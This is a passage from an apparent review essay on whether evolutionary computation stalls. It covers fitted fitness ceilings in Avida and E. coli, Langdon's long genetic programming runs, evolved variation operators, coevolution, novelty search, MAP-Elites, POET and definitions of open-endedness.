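As before, *t* is the number of generations and *w* is relative fitness. The researchers fitted *a* and *b* separately for each curve. Fitness in Avida grows by doublings, so they used its logarithm.

Ten Avida populations evolved for 200,000 generations in an environment that rewarded each of 77 logic tasks up to ten times. The hyperbola fitted all ten runs better. The smallest difference in fit was 3,150, on a statistical scale where 10 counts as very strong evidence. Anyone who followed the usual procedure would have concluded that all ten populations were approaching a ceiling.

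The researchers then took the most common program from the end of each run and used it to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations each. Seventeen of these 100 runs exceeded the fitted ceiling, and they came from five of the ten original populations. In one case the fitted ceiling was 48.5 doublings of the ancestor's fitness and the best new run reached 73.0, which is more than 20 million times the predicted maximum fitness.

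The forecasts failed because fitness in Avida rises in jumps. A new task can double a program's speed at once, and a task inside a loop can be rewarded ten times over, while improvements in copying are small and barely visible on the same graph. In the most extreme case, the original population hardly improved between generations 80,000 and 200,000. One of the new runs then gained over 20 doublings almost immediately, and several others later overtook it. If the first jump had come slightly earlier, the fitted curve would have looked very different.

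Wiser and colleagues also argue that any of the ten populations could in principle evolve into any other, because all ten descend from one ancestor through programs that could survive and reproduce. The ten fitted ceilings were all different, so at most one of them could be a true limit.

The argument is correct but matters less in practice than it seems to. A route that exists in principle may take longer than anyone could run the system. Eighty-three of the 100 new runs stayed below their ceilings, and for five of the ten populations even the hyperbola forecast too much improvement over the next 200,000 generations. One fitted ceiling was 97.0 doublings, and the best new run reached only 74.5. The experiment shows that fitted ceilings are unreliable, but not that they are usually too low.

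The task list must still limit progress at some point. If every reward doubled a program's speed, doing all 77 tasks ten times each would be worth 770 doublings, and the best populations reached about 75. They were so far from the limit that it can't have been what held them back. The population that mastered all nine tasks in the 2003 experiment had no more tasks to learn. A fixed evaluator can therefore stop one search completely and have almost no effect on another, depending on how much reward is still available.

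### What the bacteria add

Lenski and colleagues fitted a hyperbola and a power law to only the early data from the *E. coli* experiment, such as the first 20,000 generations. They report that the power law predicted later gains accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated them.

The two curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations show why this is so hard to see in advance:

| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
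|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Between generations 5,000 and 20,000, the curves are never more than about 0.03 apart, and the one with the ceiling is slightly higher. By generation 100,000 the gap is obvious. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day, so an experimenter would need about 40 years to get that far. Even at 60,000 generations, Lenski's team needed more than 1,100 competitions between strains to measure the difference reliably.

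Choosing the better-fitting curve worked for the bacteria but failed for Avida. A likely reason is that the bacterial fitness curves were fairly smooth, while Avida's populations had a few very large improvements that took a long time to appear, which made their later fitness harder to predict from the earlier data.

Growth without a ceiling can still be very slow. In the later part of the bacterial power law, each tenfold increase in the experiment's length raises fitness by only about 24%. For anyone with a fixed budget, this is hardly different from a plateau. The difference matters much more if the budget also grows or if the search can make itself faster.

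The shape of the curve is also weak evidence of what caused a slowdown. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) used 50,000 generations of the *E. coli* data to compare explanations of how mutations affect one another. The fitness curve alone could hardly distinguish between them, even when one explanation included no direct interactions between mutations. The researchers also needed data on how mutations had accumulated over time.

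### Which plateaus are real

Some of the plateaus in the record would still count as plateaus even if all of these objections were correct. The Avida population that had mastered all nine tasks could not earn a tenth reward, and the 20-bit strings could not have a 21st useful bit. In both cases the researchers knew the maximum and could see that the search had reached it.

Standish's measurements of Tierra are nearly as convincing. The late creatures were much simpler than the early ones, which would not have happened if complexity had been growing slowly. Nothing in his run of six billion instructions suggested that a jump in complexity was coming, though a late one is always possible.

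Other reports of stagnation are weaker. If a run ends soon after its score flattens, the search may have stopped, or it may be improving too slowly to notice or be between jumps. One Avida population spent more than 100,000 generations at almost the same fitness before its descendants' fitness rose sharply. The best check is to continue the run for several times its original length, from several copies of the final state. Researchers have rarely done this, though a few have carried genetic programming runs far beyond the usual stopping point.

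AM and Eurisko are harder to classify because Lenat published no curve for either. Both programs clearly became less productive, but the published record can't show whether either had reached a limit or would have kept making occasional discoveries for as long as it ran.

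## Genetic programming and programs that evolve their own variation

In genetic programming, programs attempt a problem, and a separate procedure scores them and breeds the next generation from the better ones, whereas Avida's programs copy themselves. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* made the method popular. The breeding procedure normally stays fixed, but since 1987 a few researchers have tried to make it evolve too. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has run the ordinary method for hundreds of times as many generations as usual to see whether it stops improving.

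### How to breed programs

Genetic programming usually represents each program as a tree. In the tree for (*x* × *x*) + 1, the addition is at the top, or root, with the multiplication on one branch and the 1 on the other. The computer works up from the ends of the branches, and the value at the root is the program's output.

A run starts with a population of random trees and repeats these steps:

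1. **Evaluation:** run every tree on a fixed set of test cases and add up its errors.
2. **Selection:** draw a few trees at random, often seven, and make the best one a parent.
3. **Crossover:** cut a random branch from one parent and replace it with a copy of a random branch from another.
4. **Mutation:** replace a random branch with a newly generated one. Some systems skip this step and rely on crossover.

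Suppose the goal is a program that computes *x*² + *x* + 1, and the test cases are *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The correct answers are 3, 7 and 13.

| Program | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| First parent: (*x* × *x*) + 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 6 |
| Second parent: (*x* + 1) × 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 7 |
| Child: (*x* × *x*) + (*x* + 1) | 3, 7, 13 | 0 |

Here crossover replaced the 1 in the first parent with the branch *x* + 1 from the second. Each parent has five nodes (its operations, variables and numbers), so there are 25 possible crossovers. Three give a perfect program, two cut the error to 3, and four leave the error at 6. The other 16 make it worse, even though this example was chosen to work.

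### How ordinary runs stall

A population can lose its diversity. Trees with good scores have the most offspring, and eventually nearly every tree has the same score, so selection becomes random. This happens sooner in small populations. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to approximate *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*² at 48 points. With 4,000 trees, nine of ten runs came close at all 48 points and the tenth at 47. With 500 trees, two of six runs came close at fewer than half the points. With 48 trees, none of the 11 runs solved the problem.

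In one of those small runs, the best tree from generation 19 to generation one million returned about 0.077 for every value of *x*. Trees that closely matched more of the points had appeared earlier, but their average error was larger than that of the constant, so they died out. The populations never lost their genetic variety, but the trees did the same thing with different code, like many of the Tierra creatures that Standish compared.

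Another problem is bloat, the growth of code that does nothing. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) evolved trees to behave like a six-input multiplexer, a circuit in which two inputs select which of the other four to output. By generation 400, one tree that did this perfectly had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output.

The usual explanation for bloat is that crossover can change useless code without harming the program. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their parents and found that in 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. These children left no offspring, so the average size kept rising even though no tree was improving. He predicted that the pressure to grow would disappear once trees were so big that crossover rarely hit the working code. In populations of 50, he expected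 this at about 25,000 nodes. The median size over ten long runs was 42,507 nodes, but trees sometimes grew into the millions.

Crossover also tends to break working code. After one multiplexer population had reached the maximum score, 99.6% of crossovers landed in code that could not affect the output. The other crossovers, about two per generation, hit the working code, and roughly 40% of those lowered the score. This bloat protects programs from damage, but it also makes nearly every child behave exactly like its parent.

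How much harm crossover does may depend on its design. In Cartesian genetic programming, which represents programs as graphs, researchers have long held that crossover makes the search worse. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* says mutation alone became the standard method for this reason. A survey presented at EvoStar (2026), a conference on evolutionary computing, calls the belief that crossover is ineffective a misconception.

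### A hundred thousand generations and more

The multiplexer has 64 test cases, so there are only 65 possible scores. In Langdon's first run, every tree had the maximum by generation 312, and the evaluator had nothing more to reward. The polynomial is a better test of whether improvement continues, because a program's error can almost always get smaller. Langdon and Banzhaf counted how often each run beat its own best score:

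| Trees in the population | Runs | Generations per run | Improvements per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | Under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 664 to 5,852 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 |

Progress in these runs plateaued only in the sense that it slowed, and some improvements came very late. One population of 500 improved at generation 108,763, fewer than 3,000 generations before the run ended. A population of 48 improved at generation 752,071, in a tree with more than 13 million nodes. But the gains kept getting smaller, and in six of the ten large-population runs the average error was already below 0.0001.

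Only four runs reached a million generations, and they had only 3, 7, 8 and 11 fitness improvements. The runs with hundreds or thousands of improvements all ended sooner, because bloat pushed their trees to a size limit or filled the computer's memory. The best evidence that fitness keeps rising therefore comes from these shorter runs.

Further runs produced trees with over two billion instructions, nested 20,000 levels deep. *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) again found continued innovation, but concluded that program depth was limiting it.

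### How a deep program absorbs a change

Consider this program, again with the test cases *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

((((*x* + 3) × (*x* − 1)) × (*x* − 2)) × (*x* − 3)) + *x*

Suppose a mutation changes *x* + 3, at the bottom of the tree, to *x* + 4. The table follows the change up to the root:

| Step | Values before | Values after | Tests that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mutated branch | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 |
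| Multiply by *x* − 1 | 0, 5, 12 | 0, 6, 14 | 2 |
| Multiply by *x* − 2 | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 14 | 1 |
| Multiply by *x* − 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Add *x* | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

The new program gets the same score as the old one. A fourth test, *x* = 4, would have revealed the difference, because the output changes from 46 to 52.

Multiplying by zero is an extreme case, but most operations lose some information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so the original numbers can't be recovered from the sum alone. The more operations there are between a change and the root, the more likely its effect is to be lost along the way.

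Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often a change inside a program affects its output, using ten large programs he had evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence. One position at a time, he replaced the value at every point in every tree with a random number while the program was running, then checked the program's 20 outputs. Of the 9.7 million outputs he checked, 99.7% did not change. Adding 1 instead of substituting a random number gave nearly the same result. On average, each extra level of nesting cut a change's chance of reaching the output by 18% to 28%, so 14 to 23 levels cut it a hundredfold.

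Langdon altered values in running programs rather than their code, but the effect of a code mutation deep in a tree has to reach the root by the same route. Selection for resistance to change can't fully explain why these programs are robust, because Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, found a similar effect in randomly generated polynomials with up to 750,000 operations. Deep mutations seldom affected the polynomials' scores even with 1,501 test cases, which suggests that adding more tests of the final output won't help much.

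The evaluator can't select for or against a change that has no effect on the output. Without selection, evolution "degenerates into an undirected random walk" (Langdon, 2021, *Evolving Open Complexity*). The representation and the evaluator both contribute to this problem. The language can express better programs, but the shape of a program tree keeps most small changes from affecting the output at the root, where the evaluator tests it.

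### Keeping programs shallow

The simplest remedy is to keep programs small. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies linear genetic programming, in which a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. Its theory and experiments suggest keeping programs no longer than necessary and mutating several instructions at once.

Langdon doubts that limiting size will be enough for complex tasks, because a program with many features has to be large. Restricting crossover to near the root would leave most of the tree unable to adapt. He suggests testing values inside the program, closer to where the changes happen. He also suggests building a large system out of many shallow programs side by side, each with quick access to the inputs and outputs. His 2021 sketch has 1,300 small trees, about nine levels high on average, with gaps between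 them to carry information. Langdon and Hulme (2024), in *Sustaining Evolution for Shallow Embodied Intelligence*, compare this design to a mangrove swamp. These proposals follow sensibly from the measurements, but Langdon has not shown that they keep a search improving for longer.

His latest long runs use lists of instructions instead of trees. *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2025) describes runs of up to 100,000 generations in which programs evolved to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. The programs grew to as many as four million instructions, and the later stages typically produced hundreds of improvements. So late improvement does not depend on one problem or one kind of program.

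Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, reports that long programs in these runs were also robust to crossover and mutation. But almost none of their instructions lost information, and most just moved it between storage locations. This complicates Langdon's earlier account of trees, in which a change fades as it passes through a series of lossy operations.

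Langdon has also used automated search to improve the software that runs these experiments. In *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter* (Langdon, 2025), a few hours of search made hand-written code 2% faster. The same evolution now runs slightly faster, but the children it produces are no better.

### Letting the breeding procedure evolve

If fixed operators mostly produce useless children, a search might do better by evolving its operators. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that learning needs many strategies suited to different situations, so no small set of algorithms could capture it. His scheme applied genetic programming to itself. One level evolved programs, a second evolved the methods for producing them, a third evolved the methods for producing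 those methods, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) calls it the first concrete design for a recursively self-improving AI, though being first is not evidence that evolved operators beat fixed ones.

Later projects tried narrower versions. In *Evolving Programmers*, Teller (1996) evolved the programs that did the recombining alongside the programs being recombined. The aim was to recombine more intelligently than random crossover does. The idea did not replace the fixed crossover operator, and Langdon's tree experiments more than twenty years later still chose crossover points at random.

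*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 1998) represented the operators as trees of any length and evolved them in a second population. More populations could be added, with operators acting on other operators or on their own population. Edmonds found that the language for operators had to preserve variety among the programs. For example, an operator that always returned its first parent unchanged would never damage a program, but it would soon fill the population with copies. He tested the method on the parity problem, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. His summary offers "pros and cons" and does not claim that the method beats ordinary genetic programming.

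Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, went further with what he calls autoconstructive evolution. Each program contains the code that builds its offspring, so any change to a program can also change how it reproduces. Tierra's creatures made their own offspring too, but Spector's programs must also solve a set problem. He wrote them in Push, a language with so few grammar rules that programs can easily manipulate code, including their own.

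*Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) argued that researchers had "very little clue about the best way to generate offspring", while natural methods of reproduction had themselves evolved. Early autoconstructive systems were worse at solving problems than ordinary genetic programming. The ordinary kind starts with operators that people designed, whereas Spector's systems had to discover workable ones and keep them as the programs changed. After about 15 years of work, Spector (2017) described the approach as "harder and less successful" than genetic programming, though perhaps with more potential. His best example was AutoDoG, a 2016 system that sometimes solved significant problems.

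Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017) report a more favourable result in *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*. They evolved operators as trees while searching for the best values of standard mathematical functions, and report that this reduced premature convergence and led to better solutions. But their candidates were numbers, not programs, and a small change to a number usually changes the score at least slightly. Scores therefore provide much more informative feedback on an operator there than on one that edits a deep program.

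### Why operators are harder to judge than programs

Genetic programming can score a program directly by its test results, but it can score a variation operator only by the offspring it produces, most of which are either broken or no different from their parents. Letting these operators evolve therefore adds a second search with weaker feedback than the first.

Suppose one operator improves a program once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and a better one does so twice as often. If each makes 1,000 attempts, the worse one will do at least as well about 39% of the time. With 10,000 attempts each, this falls to about 4%, but the comparison takes 20,000 program tests. Adding another level, as in Schmidhuber's scheme, multiplies the number of tests. If rules for making operators had the same odds of success, comparing two of them this way would take 20,000 new operators, each tried 10,000 times,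 for a total of 200 million program tests.

Comparing two operators also gets harder as the search goes on. If both operators' success rates fall by a factor of ten, the same comparison needs ten times as many tests. A search whose success rate is falling, as AM's was, therefore has the most trouble finding better operators when they would help most. The choice of parent programs adds more noise, since an operator can look good because it happened to be applied to programs that were easy to improve.

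This argument has limits. The search has to test the offspring anyway, so gathering information about operators takes little extra computation. A better operator also helps with every later program, so it can be worth a long wait. Some operators are also much easier to learn than others. Evolution strategies adjust only the size of their mutations, while Edmonds and Spector were trying to evolve whole procedures. In Eurisko's simulated animals, simple rules about which mutations went well together brought rapid improvement.

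The weak-feedback argument fits the record reasonably well, but other explanations are possible. Spector's early systems may have failed because Push or his rules for reproduction were badly designed, and all these projects used very little computing power by today's standards. Methods of reproduction did evolve in nature, but over billions of years and in enormous populations. A search can also avoid much of the problem by using an operator trained outside the search, such as a language model that learned from human-written code.

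## Search that rewards novelty or creates its own problems

Once most of a population does equally well on the same fixed tests, the scores give little basis for selecting among candidates. From 1990 onwards, several groups tried to replace the fixed tests. Some let the tests evolve along with the candidates, while others rewarded candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. A 2019 system generated new obstacle courses for the simulated walkers it was training.

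### Sorting networks and their parasites

Daniel Hillis, who worked at Thinking Machines, a maker of highly parallel computers, evolved sorting networks for 16 numbers in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, like the three-number sorters described earlier. People had already reduced the number of steps for 16 numbers from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

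At first the evaluator scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks on a grid, where each mated with others nearby, for up to 5,000 generations. One or a few good networks usually appeared early and spread until their variants filled the grid, and then progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 steps. Hillis blamed local optima. He also blamed the tests, because nearly all viable networks passed most of them after the first few generations.

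He then let the tests evolve too, which is called coevolution. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network in the same grid square failed to sort. Whenever a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed the flaw multiplied, and the network lost its advantage. Runs with a fixed evaluator tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 steps.

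This is good evidence that the fixed evaluator had been limiting the search, though the comparison has some weaknesses. Each generation took less computing time with parasites because a few hard tests could replace many easy ones, so some of the gain may have come from longer runs. Hillis also doesn't say how many runs he made. And he started every network with the 32 steps that most of the best human designs begin with, so evolution only had to find the rest.

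The parasites could find harder lists, but the task was always to sort them. Taylor points out that the two sides in experiments like this compete in a game the designer has specified, with no potential for developing new ones.

### How both sides settle for weak play

In 1998 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, computer scientists at Brandeis University, examined a common failure of coevolution called the "mediocre stable state", in which both sides settle into weak play and neither can gain by changing alone.

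This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical game where one population sets problems and another solves them. Solvers can use a quick method that works only on easy problems or a slower, general method that also works on hard ones. Setters earn points only when the solver succeeds, since solvers learn nothing from an impossible problem, and they earn more for hard problems.

| Solver's method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
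|---|---|---|
| Quick | Solver 2, setter 2 | Solver 0, setter 0 |
| General | Solver 1, setter 2 | Solver 4, setter 4 |

Suppose all solvers start with quick methods, all setters start with easy problems, and everyone scores 2. A mutant solver with the general method scores 1 and a mutant setter with hard problems scores 0, so both die out. Both populations would double their scores if they changed together, but a mutation changes only one side. The scores stay at 2, and someone looking only at them could not tell this from a search that has found the best possible play. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe such outcomes as a form of collusion and suggest that the success of coevolution may depend more on the task than on the details of the learning algorithm.

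Hillis's parasites could not collude in this way, because they earned points when the networks failed. In the invented game, that rule would push setters towards hard problems, and the general method would then be an advantage. But if that method takes several mutations to build, and a half-built version solves nothing, every solver scores 0 on hard problems, and selection cannot favour the solvers that are closer to succeeding. Avida had the same trouble when only EQU earned a reward. Researchers have tried rewarding setters only for problems that at least one solver can solve, or giving the highest reward to setters that win often but not always. These milder parasites also seemed to help on sorting networks.

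Coevolution can also go in circles. In a population playing rock-paper-scissors, rock players give way to paper players, then to scissors players, then to rock players again. Each new strategy beats the last, but the population never improves. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes cycling, forgetting and collapse as continuing problems, and attributes many of them to the lack of a stable reference that also keeps improving. A fixed evaluator provides only the stability.

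The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs noted in 1979 that an arms race can end with one side extinct, with one side at its optimum, with both at a local optimum, or in an endless cycle. None of these outcomes is continuing progress. Ficici and Pollack tried to avoid them by mixing cooperation with competition. In their game, one population generated strings of bits and earned points when a friendly population could predict the strings and a hostile one could not. It gained little from constant strings, which the hostile population could easily predict, or from random ones, which the friendly population could not predict.

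According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), Moran and Pollack showed in 2019 that a blend of this kind can produce greater growth in complexity. In later measurements of such a game, however, much of the complex genetic material had no adaptive use.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, removed the goal from selection altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that a score for progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. The necessary intermediate steps may score badly, so selection discards them. Their alternative, novelty search, works like this:

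1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour, such as where a robot ends up.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Use the average distance to those neighbours as the candidate's score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores.

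As a formula, the novelty of candidate *x* is

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

where *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are the nearest neighbours. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

For example, a 10-metre corridor might end in a wall, with the goal two metres behind it and the only way round through a door near the start. Earlier robots stopped at 8, 9 and 10 metres. Robot A now stops at 9.5 metres and robot B at 3. With *k* = 2, A's novelty is 0.5, because its two nearest neighbours are each half a metre away. B's are 5 and 6 metres away, so its novelty is the average, 5.5. A search that rewards closeness to the goal would breed from A, which is 2.5 metres from it, whereas novelty search would breed from B, whose offspring are better placed to find the door.

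Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared novelty search with objective-based search in simulated mazes. Both used the same algorithm to evolve small neural networks that controlled robots, and differed only in the rule for choosing parents. In the harder maze, where several dead ends led close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and objective-based search about 56,000. Novelty search also produced better walking in a simulated two-legged robot, which travelled 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 with objective-based search.

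Like the Avida experiment with EQU, the maze results are strong evidence that an evaluator alone can block a search, but weaker evidence that a search can succeed without any guidance from its designers. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, and the goal was also a position. A novelty search that described robots by how often they turned left would probably have been much less useful.

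### How a search runs out of novelty

The designer's description of behaviour also determines how much novelty there is to find. Suppose a robot in the 10-metre corridor enters the archive only if it stops at least one metre from where each archived robot stopped. The archive can never hold more than 11 robots. Once it is full, the networks may keep changing indefinitely, but every new robot will count as a variant of an old one, which is the simplest form of novelty exhaustion.

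Cutting the minimum distance to half a metre makes room for 21 robots, but the additional ones differ less from the rest. Recording something else, such as the time each robot takes, might allow real novelty again. In ordinary novelty search, the designer has to make that change.

When the description of behaviour has no upper limit, a search can always find something new, but the novelty can become trivial. Lehman and Stanley tested a maze with an opening to the outside, where robots could keep reaching new places by wandering further away. Novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, a difference small enough to be chance. Channon's example of bit strings that evolve to be ever longer is also trivial novelty.

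Lehman and Stanley expected walls and physical laws to keep the number of possible behaviours manageable, and argued that this was why novelty search differed from trying everything. If they are right, novelty search works best where the supply of new behaviours is limited, so the tasks on which it is efficient are also ones where it will run out of new behaviours to find.

Taylor and colleagues make the related criticism that novelty search produces a stream of new adaptations because it selects for them, and only if something else in the system can generate them. They considered it a major research challenge to find a measure of difference that would not need tailoring to each task.

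### Keeping the best of each kind

Pure novelty search may discard a good walker because it resembles an earlier, clumsier one. Quality-diversity algorithms avoid this by looking for many kinds of behaviour and the best example of each. *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced a simple version called MAP-Elites. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. The program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and finds the cell that matches the offspring's behaviour. It stores the offspring there if the cell is empty or the current occupant scores lower.

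Candidates compete only within their own cell, so the archive can keep a mediocre one that later leads to something useful. In the three-number sorting example, an archive with a separate cell for each program length could have kept the program AB, AC.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk. They described each gait by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values. This gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them. When the researchers damaged the robot, it used these stored gaits to find one that still worked, usually in under two minutes.

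This result was useful, but the archive had little room left. A longer search could have found better gaits for the occupied cells and perhaps filled some of the others, but it could not have found more than 15,625 kinds of gait. MAP-Elites also compares candidates within each cell by a fixed score, so it can run out of both improvements and empty cells.

### POET and the courses it made

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems change as well. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it generates itself. It starts with one nearly flat course and one walker, and then repeats these steps:

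1. **Train:** improve each walker on its own course by making many small random changes to its neural network and moving towards the ones that work.
2. **Make new courses:** mutate the courses whose walkers are doing well, for instance by widening gaps, raising stumps or roughening the ground.
3. **Filter:** reject new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefer those least like earlier courses.
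4. **Transfer:** test walkers on one another's courses, and replace a course's walker if one from elsewhere does better.

The filter deals with both failures in the invented game, since setters cannot stay with easy problems or jump to hopeless ones. Transfers let a walker learn a skill on one course and use it on another. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a gait with one knee close to the floor. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand straighter. The improved walker later returned to the flat course and replaced the original.

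Wang and colleagues took some of the hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimisation method. The new walkers failed. On a course with wide gaps, for example, a walker stopped at the edge, which avoided the penalty for falling, and never learned to jump. The researchers also trained walkers on a series of steadily harder courses leading straight to each target. This worked for some of the easier targets but for none of those they classed as extremely challenging. POET itself solved no extremely challenging courses when they switched off transfers.

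The comparison with direct training is biased towards POET in one respect. POET keeps only courses that its own walkers can learn, so Wang and colleagues tested the other methods on problems that POET was bound to have solved. The experiment shows that some solutions are easier to reach by training on other problems first, but not that POET would beat direct training on a course that someone else had chosen. POET also has no way to aim for a particular course.

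POET also had fixed parts. The rule for scoring a walker never changed, and every course consisted of the same few kinds of obstacle, described by a short list of numbers. *Enhanced POET* (2020), by many of the same researchers, replaced that list with small neural networks that could draw a much wider variety of landscapes. The original version gradually slowed in creating new courses that it eventually solved, while the enhanced one was still adding them at a steady rate when the run ended. The researchers had also improved the novelty measure and the transfer rule, so the gain may not be entirely due to the new landscapes. Still, the result fits the corridor example. A search that generates its own problems can run out of new ones if its way of describing them allows too little variety.

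### What might keep evolution going

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, asked in a 2001 essay for *Nature* why artificial life had not become more lifelike. He suggested four possible reasons:

- Researchers had set a few parameters wrongly.
- Their models were too simple and fell below some threshold of complexity.
- Their computers were not powerful enough.
- Their models lacked something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

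Brooks offered these as conjectures and tested none of them. The experiments that varied Tierra's processor-sharing rule and the size of Avida's populations bear on the first and third, but they covered only narrow ranges. The fourth is the hardest to test because it doesn't specify what to add.

Researchers at a 2015 workshop in York also asked what counts as open-ended evolution. Taylor and colleagues report that the participants sorted its signs into two broad groups. One was a continuing supply of adaptive novelty, such as new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions, or improvements in the ability to evolve. (A major transition occurs when separate reproducing things become parts of a larger one, as single cells did when animals evolved.) The other was growing complexity, either in individual organisms or in the interactions between them. A world might show one of these signs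 and not the others, so a single test for open-endedness could easily mislead.

Taylor proposed five requirements at the workshop. Individuals must reproduce robustly and be able to have more complex offspring, and mutations must lead from one viable individual to another. The world must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions, and something must keep driving evolution. Taylor argued that a system would need these things, but did not present them as results from experiments that removed each one.

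The participants disagreed about how much was missing. Nathaniel Virgo suggested that larger search spaces, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time might be enough, and that changing environments and coevolution might be unnecessary. Others thought that major transitions might require an entirely new mechanism. Steen Rasmussen, who works on artificial cells, warned that adding complexity without a guiding principle was likely to produce "black tar". In simulations of an artificial cell he had designed, evolution could improve only its metabolic rate.

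David Ackley and Guillaume Beslon both pointed to a more basic limit. Each major transition produces larger individuals and therefore smaller populations. In a finite world, Ackley argued, the process must end with a population of one. He proposed testing instead whether a system that has reached a ceiling can rise above it with more space or memory, without a redesign. This is more practical than testing for endlessness, and it shows whether the system was limited by its size or by its design.

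Taylor had earlier distinguished open-ended evolution, in which successful new individuals keep appearing, from creative evolution, in which organisms find new ways of sensing and acting on the world. He developed the idea in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), which distinguishes exploring a space of possible behaviours from enlarging it. MAP-Elites explores a space when it fills another cell in its grid. Feathers that first kept an animal warm and later helped it fly would enlarge a space, because they connect two previously separate kinds of behaviour.

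Taylor argued that the factors usually said to keep evolution going, such as changing environments and competition between organisms, only drive exploration of an existing space of possibilities. On this view, enlarging that space requires components with properties in more than one domain, as feathers have, or parts that can combine into things with new properties. This argument explains how coevolution can remain active for a long time without enlarging the space, but nobody has tested it by building two worlds that differ only in whether they have such components or parts.

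Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or proofs, and tries to predict later ones. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both:

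- **novel**: for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*)
- **learnable**: for any item *T*, seeing more of the earlier items reduces the error, so *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

A program that counts 1, 2, 3 is soon predictable, so it is not novel. A series of fair coin flips fails both tests, because the observer's expected error is the same for every flip and doesn't fall as the observer sees more of them. The definition therefore excludes random noise, which a crude measure of novelty would reward. But it makes open-endedness depend on the observer. Geb's later networks might count as open-ended only for an observer who could understand them. The definition also describes what an open-ended system would produce but not how to build one, so it doesn't propose a cause that could be removed.

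Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, came closest to testing a list of causes directly. They proposed four conditions:

- Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of passing it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- There must be no limit in principle on how large and complex they can become.

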